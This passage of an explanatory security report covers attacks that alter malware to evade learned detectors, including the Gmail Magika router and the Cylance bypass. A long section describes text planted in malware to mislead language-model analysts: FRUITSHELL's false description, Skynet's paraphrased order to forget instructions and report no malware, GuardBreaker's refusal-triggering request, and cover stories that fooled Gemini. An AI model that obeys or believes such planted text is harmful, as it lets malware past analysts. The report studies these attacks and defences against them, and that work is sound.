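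Scano and colleagues also attacked the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, using the number that flagged an app as the score and allowing 10 queries. On average, 27 per cent of the products flagged the original apps and 13 per cent flagged the altered ones. Signing the apps again with a new certificate, which changes a file's fingerprint but not its code, lowered the share to 22 per cent, so part of the drop didn't come from misleading a model. Some products probably still flagged most of the altered apps. In the malware families that Scano and colleagues list, the average number of products that did so ranged from 6 to 15, which would count as malware under the five-product rule behind the EMBER2024 labels.

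Scano and colleagues did not design DroidBreaker to satisfy the plausibility or preprocessing constraints. They argue that malware has to get past a detector, and that fooling a human analyst is a different goal. They add that nobody has asked analysts whether copied code looks more natural than disguised code. As for preprocessing, they know of no learned malware detector that removes unused code first, a step that is difficult to do reliably. These arguments are reasonable for today's detectors, but a defender who knows about an attack can add a check for it.

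### Windows programs

*PhantomCall* (2026) measures how well such checks work for an attack that modifies Windows malware. The attack's targets include detectors that use a program's call graph, a map of which functions call which others. It adds small functions that run but have no effect, and uses the detector's score to decide where to put them. Mistakes are easier to make on Windows than on Android, where the system manages more of the program's memory. The added code must leave the processor's working values unchanged.

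With thresholds set to flag 0.1 or 1 per cent of harmless files, the best version of the attack succeeded on 85 to 100 per cent of the malware, depending on the detector. MalConv reads a file's raw bytes, and MalGraph combines the call graph with information about the code inside each function. Most of the successful variants against these two changed the program at only one point. SAFE+GNN uses only the call graph and averages over all the functions, so the attack had to add thousands of functions at each point to shift the average, much like adding good words to spam. When the researchers changed the program's flow in the same way but added no functions, the success rate against SAFE+GNN at the 0.1 per cent threshold fell from 97.4 to 0.9 per cent.

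They tested behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. They ran each original twice to measure how much its calls to Windows varied between runs, then ran the altered version once. The altered version passed if its calls differed from the original's by less than a set limit, which was high enough to cover the variation in almost all of the originals. This is more careful than comparing single runs, but it is lenient for malware that behaves consistently, because the most erratic samples set the limit. Between 86 and 97 per cent of the altered programs passed, and 147 of 1,706 failed. The MalConv and MalGraph variants most often failed because the malware reads extra data from a fixed position in its own file, and the added code had moved that data.

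The researchers then tried simple checks for traces of the attack. A check for executable code outside the usual section of the file caught every altered program, but also flagged 9.5 per cent of 6,867 harmless ones. A narrower check, for an extra section in which no function calls another, caught 99.9 per cent of altered programs and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Making the added functions call each other cut the share caught to 10.5 per cent, but also cut the attack's success against SAFE+GNN from 85.0 to 50.7 per cent at the 1 per cent threshold. Making an attack robust to preprocessing can therefore leave it less effective once the attacker also has to evade such checks.

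### Recorded behaviour

Some detectors run a suspicious program in a sandbox and classify the sequence of calls it makes to Windows functions. Here too, the attacker can safely add calls but not remove them. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) use the gradient to find the position where an extra call affects the model most. Editing recorded sequences directly fooled the detector about 99 per cent of the time. On one dataset this took 27 added calls on average, compared with 202 for an earlier method.

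The same malware makes different calls from one run to the next, because of timing, network conditions or deliberate delays. A call the attacker added to suit one recording may be in the wrong position in the next. Digregorio and colleagues therefore ran each original five times and planned the added calls either for the longest recording or for several recordings at once. They then altered the malware and ran it five more times.

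In the best case, 72 of 73 runs evaded the detector. This was the narrowest setting, where few kinds of call were available to add (about 6 to 9 of the 300 or so that the sandbox records) and additions were limited to 5 per cent of the sequence. When Digregorio and colleagues included malware with any number of available calls, between 57 and 87 per cent of runs evaded the detector. Planning for several recordings usually worked better than planning for the longest one.

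Digregorio and colleagues also ran the altered malware against a second detector that they had not used to plan the changes, and 47 to 63 per cent of runs evaded it. At its recommended threshold, which allows 0.1 per cent false positives, this detector couldn't reliably recognise even the original malware. So for this test they loosened the threshold until the detector flagged between 10 and 32.5 per cent of harmless programs, which is far too many for ordinary use.

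In a test by Digregorio and colleagues, 89 per cent of the altered malware kept its behaviour. A sample passed if each call that appeared in every usable run of the original also appeared in at least one run of the altered version. They consider this figure a lower bound, since natural variation could explain some failures. But the test is also lenient, because altered malware that worked in only one of five runs could still pass.

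### Network traffic

The side effects are more predictable when an attacker disguises a network connection. Detectors often summarise each connection in a few totals and averages that depend on one another. Suppose malware sends 10 packets in two seconds, and the attacker adds 10 packets of 100 bytes each in the same two seconds to lower the average packet size.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
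| Packets | 10 | 20 |
| Total bytes | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Average packet size in bytes | 500 | 300 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 10 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 3,000 |

The attacker wanted to change one feature but changed five. A feature-space attack could set the average to 300 and leave the other values alone, but no real connection has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 300. Treating the features as independent can therefore make a detector look easier to evade than it is.

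The attacker can calculate these side effects, which is rarely possible with a program. The replies are harder to predict because they depend on the software at the other end. This isn't a problem for malware that reports to the attacker's own server, because the attacker controls both ends.

### What the earlier success rates were worth

A success rate measured in the feature space is at best an upper limit on what an attacker can do with real objects, and only if the researchers allowed every change that real objects allow. A success rate for rebuilt programs that have passed only a smoke test is also an upper limit, and the true rate can be far lower. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, once repaired, still evaded DREBIN and SecSVM every time, but only 64 or 76 per cent of its apps kept their behaviour, depending on which of the two reported counts is right. AdvDroidZero's average success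 rate on the older apps falls from 84 per cent to about 48 per cent when only working apps count. Of the ADE apps that Scano and colleagues ran, 16 per cent still behaved like the originals.

Most of the evasive programs produced by DroidBreaker and *PhantomCall* passed stricter tests of behaviour. The earlier researchers were right that working malware can evade learned detectors, but they overestimated how reliably their own tools could produce it.

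## Do these attacks defeat detectors in use, and do criminals use them?

DroidBreaker roughly halved the share of VirusTotal products that flagged its Android malware, but a file scanner is only one of the defenses an attacker may face. An email service may also check an attachment's name, compare the file with known threats, and identify its type before choosing a scanner. Each extra check is another obstacle for an attacker but can also be a new weak point, as researchers at Google found in 2025 with a Gmail model that doesn't look for malware.

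### Misrouting an attachment in Gmail

Gmail checks attachments in three stages, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). First, a fast scan looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, file-type classifiers select a specialised scanner for the file, because running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. The selected scanner then looks for one kind of malware, such as malicious PDFs.

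One of the classifiers in the second stage is Magika, a neural network that Google built and released as open source. It reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and gives a probability for each file type it supports. Google reported that Magika improved the F1 score for identifying file types by 12 per cent over the earlier rule-based system. This allowed Google to send 11 per cent more files to its specialised document scanners.

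Fooling Magika was easier than fooling one of those scanners. An attacker has to hide what a malicious PDF does to get it past a PDF scanner, but only has to make it look like another type of file to fool Magika, so that it goes to the scanner for Windows programs, for example. When Magika's developers described it, they acknowledged that they hadn't designed it to resist tampering and invited others to send them adversarial examples. The attacker also had to consider only the bytes that Magika read.

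The attack was white-box because Gmail used the same model parameters that Google had published. Nasr and colleagues suspected this, and tests with files sent through Gmail supported their suspicion. They could therefore calculate gradients on their own copy of the model, without sending Gmail thousands of queries.

Their search adapts other researchers' method for attacking language models. It uses the gradient to choose bytes, tries new values for them, keeps the change that misleads Magika most, and repeats. When the search could change any byte, five changes were enough to fool Magika on 90 per cent of 1,130 test files, ten from each of 113 file types.

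Many of those files would no longer have opened. For seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript, Nasr and colleagues therefore limited the search to bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments. With this limit, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90 per cent of cases. With no cap on the number of changed bytes, the attack always worked.

The 90 per cent figure is the rate for fooling Magika, not for getting malware through Gmail. As a proof of concept against the whole system, Nasr and colleagues sent one malicious PDF to a second account of their own, with the Gmail team's permission, and it arrived. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed and altered it further to fool older file-type tools. They had also removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of how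 Magika classified it. Gmail blocked ".exe" files outright.

A simple rule about file names therefore protected Gmail users from the most convenient version of the attack. Removing the extension can also stop the file from opening on the recipient's computer. This PDF opened correctly on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

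### Repairing the router

Google could stop the white-box attack by training a new model and keeping its parameters secret. But an attacker could still use the public code to train substitute models and try a transfer attack. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways of making the private model differ from the public one. Acting as the attacker, they trained substitutes on data from a collection of 20 million files.

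| Defence | How well the attack still worked | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a different random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes and one substitute, and more with extra substitutes | Little |
| Secretly change which bytes the model reads | Over 90% success with enough substitutes | Little |
| Train the public model so that its gradients differ from the private model's | Weaker at first, but stronger as the attacker trained more substitutes | Little |
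| Train on adversarial inputs with up to 10 changed bytes | Near 100% success once the attacker changed more bytes than that | Fell from 99% to 97% |
| The same, with up to 15 changed bytes | The same | Fell below 90% |

Google adopted a defence that scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks through several rounds of substitution and mixing. The full cipher would make nearly identical blocks look unrelated, leaving the model few patterns to learn, but a single round preserves enough structure for a model trained on scrambled bytes to tell file types apart. An attacker without the key has to train substitute models on bytes scrambled in other ways, and changes that fool those models mostly fail against Gmail's model.

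To test this, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 substitutes with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once. Even this well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. Nasr and colleagues report that one round of scrambling has little effect on accuracy, but further rounds reduce it significantly. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail, and the original attacks no longer work there.

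Changing 50 bytes is fairly easy. Nasr and colleagues point out that most common formats have room for over 1,000 changed bytes near the start of the file. Changing many bytes, even at random, still sometimes fools the defended model, so the byte counts are better for comparing defences than for estimating an attacker's effort. The defence removes the advantage that the public model gave attackers. However, someone who stole the key and parameters could still use gradients, and someone who could send enough queries wouldn't need gradients.

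### Earlier attacks on commercial products

Six years earlier, researchers had beaten a commercial learned detector, Cylance's antivirus product, with a version of the good-word attack. The product used a neural network to classify programs. In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that it had reverse-engineered the product and found a strong bias towards a particular video game. SC Media reported that Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Adding text strings from the game to the end of a malicious program often made the product classify it as benign.

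In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight reported that the attack succeeded with all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. Cylance found a success rate of 50 per cent in its own tests.

Cylance sent out an automatic patch three days after the announcement. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described the patch in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Cylance added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company considered the problem fully fixed. The center expected the patch to stop attacks using the published strings and make similar attacks harder, but thought attackers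 could almost certainly still evade the detector by manipulating the remaining features.

The second case was a transfer attack on email filtering. Proofpoint's email protection service wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it checked. An attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the scoring model on them, and use the copy to write malicious emails that the real model would rate favourably, according to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

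INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, nevertheless lists the severity as low in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), at 3.7 out of 10. One reason may be that the researchers had beaten only one part of the product. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, note that its other defences still worked. They class the attack among the cases where the vendor took remedial action, but don't describe a specific fix.

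The antivirus company Kaspersky attacked a neural network similar to the one in its own product. It had trained the network on about 300 million files and set the threshold so that only one harmless file in 100,000 would raise an alarm. At that threshold, the network caught about 60 per cent of the malware. Using full knowledge of the network, Kaspersky got about 89 per cent of the malicious files past it, and adding strings alone got 80 per cent past. Adding one standard section to every file, instead of tailoring the changes to each file, worked for only 17 per cent.

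Kaspersky then assumed that the model ran on its own servers, so an attacker could extract the features and scan files but not see the parameters. Attacks built on substitute models worked about as well as the white-box attack, although they took more steps. The substitutes had different designs and training files, which made this a harder test of transfer than the one by Biggio and colleagues.

These are feature-space results. Kaspersky limited the changes to those that adding new sections could plausibly produce, but for simplicity it ignored some side effects of adding strings. It also attacked only the model, while the product also includes behavioural detection, hand-written rules and human analysts.

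Two of the defences Kaspersky tried on the network failed. A third recognised half of the adversarial files but also wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the unaltered ones. For malware, Kaspersky relied mainly on the product's other layers. But after also attacking its spam model, DeepQuarantine, it added protections to that model, according to a company article on the security site Vulners.

### Would an attacker bother with gradients?

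In all these cases, the attackers were researchers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that this is typical and that real attackers get past learned detectors with simple tactics. The group includes researchers from Meta and Norton, and Pierazzi, who led the code-copying attack on Android detectors. As evidence, the group collected 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection and analysed entries to a 2021 contest in fooling phishing detectors.

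The usual explanation is that criminals have easier methods. A malware author can buy or download a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program so that its contents are hard to read. Raff and colleagues argue that this is an easier way past modern antivirus products than crafting adversarial inputs. They also reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and found only one that clearly involved criminals. Fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check, then obtained $77 million through false invoices. They fooled the model by imitating real people rather than by calculating small changes to an image.

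Attackers also often lack the access that published attacks assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1 per cent described a system open to white-box evasion by outsiders, while 34.6 per cent described one open to black-box evasion. About 37 per cent said outsiders could send no queries, 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. Eight of the eleven published black-box attacks that the paper compared with these answers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries.

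The survey covers AI systems in general, and only about one respondent in seven worked in cybersecurity. Some newer attacks also need far fewer queries. DroidBreaker used at most 40 per app in its black-box tests, which might fit within even the tighter limits. But laboratory success rates may not carry over to commercial services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on image classifiers work less well against real cloud services than earlier papers suggested.

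Network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic inside an organisation, are the hardest for attackers to access. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that an outsider can't normally query one or see its output. To train a substitute, the attacker needs traffic similar to the real detector's training data, and still has to turn any adversarial input developed against the substitute into real packets.

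ElShehaby and Matrawy add that most researchers test attacks on a model that never changes, while many organisations retrain theirs on recent data. In their experiments, regular retraining made gradient attacks less effective, even with no adversarial inputs in the new training data. In a second paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they argue that the most practical attacks on network detectors are blind changes to the traffic, made without gradients or queries. These attacks are easy to produce, but their results are inconsistent.

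Their argument is strongest for a detector that one organisation trains on its own traffic and keeps private, and weaker for a product that anyone can buy or download, as the bypass of Cylance's detector showed.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues accept that these attacks are possible, but argue that most organisations can manage the risk without a robust model, meaning one trained to resist them. Such a model costs more to train and is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. They compare the expected cost of errors from the two models. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training costs are ignored, the two models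 break even when

z = A × p

With 95 per cent accuracy and attacks making up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model can therefore lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still be worthwhile. Training Magika to resist 10-byte changes reduced its accuracy from 99 to 97 per cent. By this formula, the training would be worthwhile only if more than about 2 per cent of files were adversarial. That assumes the training worked, but it failed once the attacker changed more bytes.

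The answer depends heavily on assuming that all errors cost the same, but one missed piece of ransomware can cost far more than ten harmless files held up by mistake. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in Raff and colleagues' example can lose about 8.7 percentage points under the same comparison. Raff and colleagues recognise this problem and advise organisations to estimate the cost and frequency of attacks before choosing.

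Raff and colleagues also recommend cheaper measures, such as restricting who can query a model, retraining it often enough that attacks go out of date, and having people check a random sample of its verdicts, which also gives an estimate of p. They make an exception for software that attackers can take apart on their own computers, and they consider robust training one of the few workable answers to the Cylance attack. They expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option if defenders keep closing the other routes.

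### The reply from the Gmail case

Nasr and colleagues agree that attackers have rarely used gradients against real systems and that easier methods usually exist. They present Gmail as a case where an attacker should have preferred a gradient attack. Google had published the parameters, so the attacker needed no queries and no substitute model. Fooling the router also took much less work than hiding malicious behaviour from a scanner built to find it.

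This shows that a gradient attack could be the sensible choice, but not that any criminal has used one. Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could make random changes, test them on the public model and keep the best, without calculating a gradient. Having a copy of the model to test on mattered most. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, because a model that anyone can download falls within the exception that Raff and colleagues make.

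No criminal use of these attacks is known, but it could have gone unrecognized, because an evasive file rarely shows how its author made it, and files that fool every detector may never reach an analyst. Security companies do keep finding simpler evasion methods, which often work.

### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

Malware authors now use language models to write and vary their code. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in November that Google had identified PROMPTFLUX, malware that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code every hour to avoid antivirus detection. Each rewrite can defeat a signature for the previous version, but a learned detector may still detect the malware if its features stay the same.

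The security company Arctic Wolf found that 39 per cent of the AI-assisted malware samples it analysed were not detected by any signature-based antivirus products when the company collected them. That figure doesn't show how well learned detectors would have done. Only 1.4 per cent of the samples were linked to known targeted attacks or attackers, so many may never have harmed anyone.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is more reassuring. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 malware samples that used AI or merely borrowed an AI brand. Only 12 of them turned up on customers' computers, and the company's products detected all 12. Most of the others were demonstrations, tests by security teams or conventional malware with an AI-themed name.

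Seven of the 12 were versions of the FunkSec ransomware, which its developers compiled within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign that they used a language model. The most widespread sample was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. The attackers had obtained a certificate for it, and the valid digital signature at first kept Palo Alto's static detection from flagging it. Behavioural checks then picked out the unusual signer and the packed contents, and a sandbox confirmed that the app was malicious.

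Unit 42's figures probably understate how much AI-written malware is in use. The team searched for exact file fingerprints, so it would have missed rewritten versions of the same programs, including any that change every hour. Its records cover only the computers of Palo Alto's customers and end in June 2025, before Google reported PROMPTFLUX. The perfect detection rate also leaves out any attacks that the company's products failed to record.

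Some malware now also carries text meant to mislead a language model that inspects it, and this requires no gradient either. Many intruders don't need to get a malicious file past a detector because, for example, they can log in with a working password. Unit 42's annual study, as reported in TechRadar's *AI is helping hackers make new malware faster*, attributes most intrusions to weaknesses in identity, such as stolen or poorly protected accounts, and to connected online services.

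## How can text inside malware mislead a language model that inspects it?

Security teams now use language models to help read suspicious files. For example, VirusTotal's Code Insight explains code in plain language, and Microsoft's Defender has an assistant that analyses files. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALIBI* that most programs are too long for a model to read byte by byte, so other software first extracts the informative parts, such as readable strings, the names of the system functions the program calls, version details and timestamps. The model receives this text with the analyst's question and returns a verdict and an explanation.

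Whoever writes malware controls much of the text inside it. If that text includes a sentence that looks like an instruction, a model that doesn't separate the analyst's question from the file may follow it, which researchers call prompt injection. The analyst's software can mark where the file begins and ends, and developers train models to ignore instructions inside it. But according to *GuardBreaker*, an article the antivirus company ESET published in September 2026, today's models have no reliable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. Even a model that ignores the file's instructions can misjudge the program if it believes a false statement in the file about what the program does.

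An attacker can try to mislead a language model by writing a sentence in the malware, but cannot know whether it will work without access to the analyst's system. A numerical classifier has no instructions to override, and the meaning of added text does not affect it, so the attacker has to find changes that shift its score.

Planting the sentence is also much easier than altering a program's code. Programming languages let programmers leave comments, which the computer skips when it runs the program, so adding one to malware doesn't change how the malware works. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) describes one such comment as creating two readings of the same bytes, because an AI scanner may read text that the program ignores when it runs.

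### Orders and false descriptions

The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, according to *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study from Cisco's threat research group, Talos. FRUITSHELL is a reverse shell, a script that makes a victim's computer connect to the attacker's and run the attacker's commands. In a two-line comment at the top, its author tells AI tools that they needn't analyse the file and that it only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so.

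Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to find weaknesses by breaking into their systems. But Google's threat researchers reported it in real use. In the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Talos found its comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, and they ranged from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL. The copying shows that several people thought the comment worth including, but they may never have checked whether it worked.

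FRUITSHELL is one of four malware families in the Talos study, along with PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Talos collected 84 distinct samples of them from January 2025 to July 2026. It tracks them with CAIRN, a toolkit for hunting and classifying malware that involves AI. Fetterman's *Introducing CAIRN* (2026) describes the toolkit. Because Talos searches for text aimed at AI tools, the 84 samples don't show how common such text is in malware generally.

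*Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter (Cadieux, 2026), mentions a later and more elaborate technique called "template spraying", which aims to trick specific language models. MANTLEMAZE also exploits flawed drivers, the software that lets Windows control hardware, to switch off a computer's security software, so its makers don't depend on the planted text alone.

Talos found that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs. Cadieux gives the same figure for the techniques in general, but Fetterman applies it only to the best ones, so the average is presumably lower. The figure also doesn't measure how often malware got past a product that combines a language model with other checks. But if the added comment doesn't itself expose the file as malicious, a trick that usually fails may still be useful to an attacker, because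 adding it takes almost no effort.

In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal a program that its author had named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a string in the program that instructs any model reading it to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and report that it has found no malware. Check Point tested the program on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the instruction and continued the analysis. According to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*, the analysis system also reported that the program "attempts a prompt injection attack".

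Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls Skynet the first documented case of malware that uses prompt injection against AI detection, although Talos traces the technique to FRUITSHELL. Skynet barely worked as malware. It set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research thought it looked like a prototype or an isolated component and could only guess at the author's motives. Two models resisted Skynet's one crude injection attempt, which is weak evidence about better-written text or other models.

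### Making the model refuse

ESET found a technique it named GuardBreaker in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group is known to use and that brings in further malware. In a comment in the script, the attackers had asked for help with building a nuclear weapon. The technique doesn't require the model to obey or believe anything in the file.

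Developers train language models to decline such requests. If a model mistakes the comment for part of the analyst's request, it may refuse before it reaches the malicious code. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on how the rest of the system handles a refusal. An automated system that blocks only the files the model calls malicious would let this one through.

The evidence that the attackers were targeting language models is fairly strong. The request has no function in the script, and it is hard to see why they would include it unless they expected a language model to read the file. In other recent attacks, the same group checked whether the victim's computer was running well-known analysis tools. There is no comparable evidence that the technique worked. Markovic covered the script at the end of August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026). A week later,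 BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) noted that public reporting had not identified any model or product that the technique had bypassed.

Attackers had already tried similar text in software packages, which developers download and build into their own programs. According to ESET, the security company Socket found fake system instructions and forbidden content in malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The text came before the harmful code, so a model reading from the top would process it first. Another company, StepSecurity, examined the same campaign and found an instruction to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

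In a separate case, the main file of a JavaScript package repeated a stock phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times. This was apparently meant to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so that the model would not read the malicious code that followed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts*, describes Gaslight, malware for Apple computers that tries to make AI-assisted analysis show errors. In these cases too, the evidence shows what the attackers attempted but not how often it worked.

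### A cover story

Choi and colleagues tested a subtler approach on real malware. They added a section of text, which the computer never executes, to each program. The text described the program as part of a genuine security product and its suspicious abilities as normal for such a product. They also changed details such as the version number to match. The text contained no instructions for the model, and the suspicious evidence stayed visible. The attack worked if the model accepted the innocent explanation.

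The story is plausible because security products and malware share many abilities. Both may capture the screen, read the clipboard, watch other programs and start automatically with the computer. Knowledge of this overlap can lead a model to accept the text, so the attack exploits the same general knowledge that makes a language model useful to an analyst.

Choi and colleagues took 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection. They asked each model for a verdict of benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious, with one query per file. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of the unaltered programs malicious, so they used those 35 to measure the attack. They also adapted the story for 40 malicious Linux programs. The table shows the number of each verdict after the change.

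| Model | Windows: benign | Windows: any verdict below malicious | Linux: benign | Linux: any verdict below malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

When Choi and colleagues planted direct orders instead, Gemini rated none of the 35 Windows programs benign. A model that resists planted commands can therefore still be misled by a false story about the program's purpose. Gemini rated 14 of the 35 benign when the story described an academic sample, 18 when it described an authorised penetration test, and 29 when it described a security product testing itself. Only the last story gave a specific reason for each suspicious ability. Adding matching version details and other metadata raised the total only to 30, so the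 story accounted for nearly all of the effect.

The same story was less convincing for the Linux programs because many of them resembled botnet malware, which takes over small connected devices and uses them together. A security product would have little reason to do that.

The figures for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 may overstate the attack's success, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts. A program that GPT-5.5 Pro had already rated suspicious before the change still counts as a success for the attacker. The attack did have some effect on GPT-5.5 Pro, whose stated confidence fell even where its verdict stayed the same. A verdict of "suspicious" also helps the attacker if analysts review files rated "malicious" first. The worst results came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three models, which Check Point Research was already listing among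 the leading models in June 2025.

Choi and colleagues didn't run the altered programs. They argue that the malware must still work because they didn't change its code or its list of imported functions. That argument is stronger than the one for the code-copying attacks on Android malware, but the problems with those attacks only became apparent when someone ran the apps.

The same change made Windows Defender miss 10 of the 39 Windows programs it had originally detected, even though Defender doesn't process the story's meaning. Choi and colleagues attribute the misses to the added section, which altered file features that Defender's signatures and heuristics rely on.

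### Claims that need checking

Fetterman's main advice is to treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. A model that followed this rule perfectly would ignore the orders in Skynet and wouldn't treat the request in GuardBreaker as the analyst's own. It could still accept FRUITSHELL's false description or a cover story, because these mislead the model as false evidence rather than as instructions. The model also has to consider that such statements come from a suspect and may be false.

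Choi and colleagues gave Gemini a more sceptical prompt, which told it that the attacker controls the strings and metadata and that it should verify any claim a file contains about itself. With these few sentences of instruction, the number of malicious programs that Gemini rated benign fell from 29 to 15 out of 35, which is still 43 per cent. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a scanner for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an AI agent. The scanner combines a similar prompt with fixed checks for known kinds of planted text, but the researchers acknowledge that neither measure establishes that it can resist an attacker.

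A stronger safeguard is to have ordinary software check the claims before the model sees them. If a string names a well-known security company as the program's maker, the software can examine the file's digital signature and compare the name on the certificate. It can then label the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted for the model. Choi and colleagues recommend this but haven't built or tested it. Even a valid signature wouldn't prove that the program is safe, as Unit 42 found with the signed recipe app.

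Microsoft's *Project Ire* presents a system that reverse-engineers a file and ties every claim in its verdict to a function, behaviour or artifact it observed. In early tests on public collections of Windows drivers, it reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. These figures measure ordinary accuracy, not resistance to planted text. Requiring evidence for every claim would not stop a model from citing a planted string, which is also an artifact in the file, but it would let a human reviewer see that a benign verdict rested on the program's own description of itself.

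### Refusals and warning signs

The most direct fix for GuardBreaker is to change what happens after a refusal. BugsToday advises sending any file that the model won't process for further examination instead of approving it. The same rule would cover errors and files that the model read only in part. Under this rule, a refusal no longer gets malware approved, but analysts have more work. ESET warns that attackers could also steer AI agents towards actions that need human approval, which would cause delays. Someone who could trigger refusals with little effort might likewise try to overwhelm analysts with files to review.

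Other kinds of analysis can reduce that workload because they don't interpret sentences. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, describes such planted text as a practical trick against systems that rely on a language model first, and notes that pattern matching, code parsing and behavioural rules still work. A sandbox would record FRUITSHELL opening a connection to the attacker regardless of the text in its comment. These methods have weaknesses too, and Windows Defender's misses show that one change to a file can affect two kinds of analysis.

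The planted text can also serve as evidence against the file. Fetterman argues that it is always detectable because it must be in plain text for the model to read it. Talos recommends flagging any program that contains instructions to analysis systems, since ordinary software has little reason to include them. This should work well for FRUITSHELL's comment, which nine other scripts repeated word for word. A skill for an AI agent is harder to judge this way, because some of its legitimate content is instructions to a model.

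A cover story that presents malware as legitimate software contains no instructions to the model, so a search for instructions would miss it. But the story can contradict the rest of the file. When it did in small pilot tests by Choi and colleagues, the model described the program as masquerading. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes also treated the story itself as suspicious, reasoning that genuine products rarely contain text defending their legitimacy to reverse engineers.

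## Why do intrusion detectors that score 99 per cent fail on another network?

Learned detectors can also fail badly when nobody is trying to mislead them, and researchers have measured this most often in network intrusion detection. Most of these detectors classify flows, which are summaries of each connection's packets, bytes and timing, without inspecting the data the connection carries.

Researchers usually train and test a detector on the same public collection of labelled flows, and the scores are often nearly perfect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists several papers with results around 99 per cent. But the same kinds of detector often miss most attacks in traffic from elsewhere.

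### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. It can occur when a company trains a detector on traffic from an accounting firm and installs it in a hospital.

- The inputs may change, which is called covariate shift. The hospital's scanners send large image files all day, and the firm had nothing like them. The correct verdict on any given flow is the same in both places, but many flows are now unlike the training examples.
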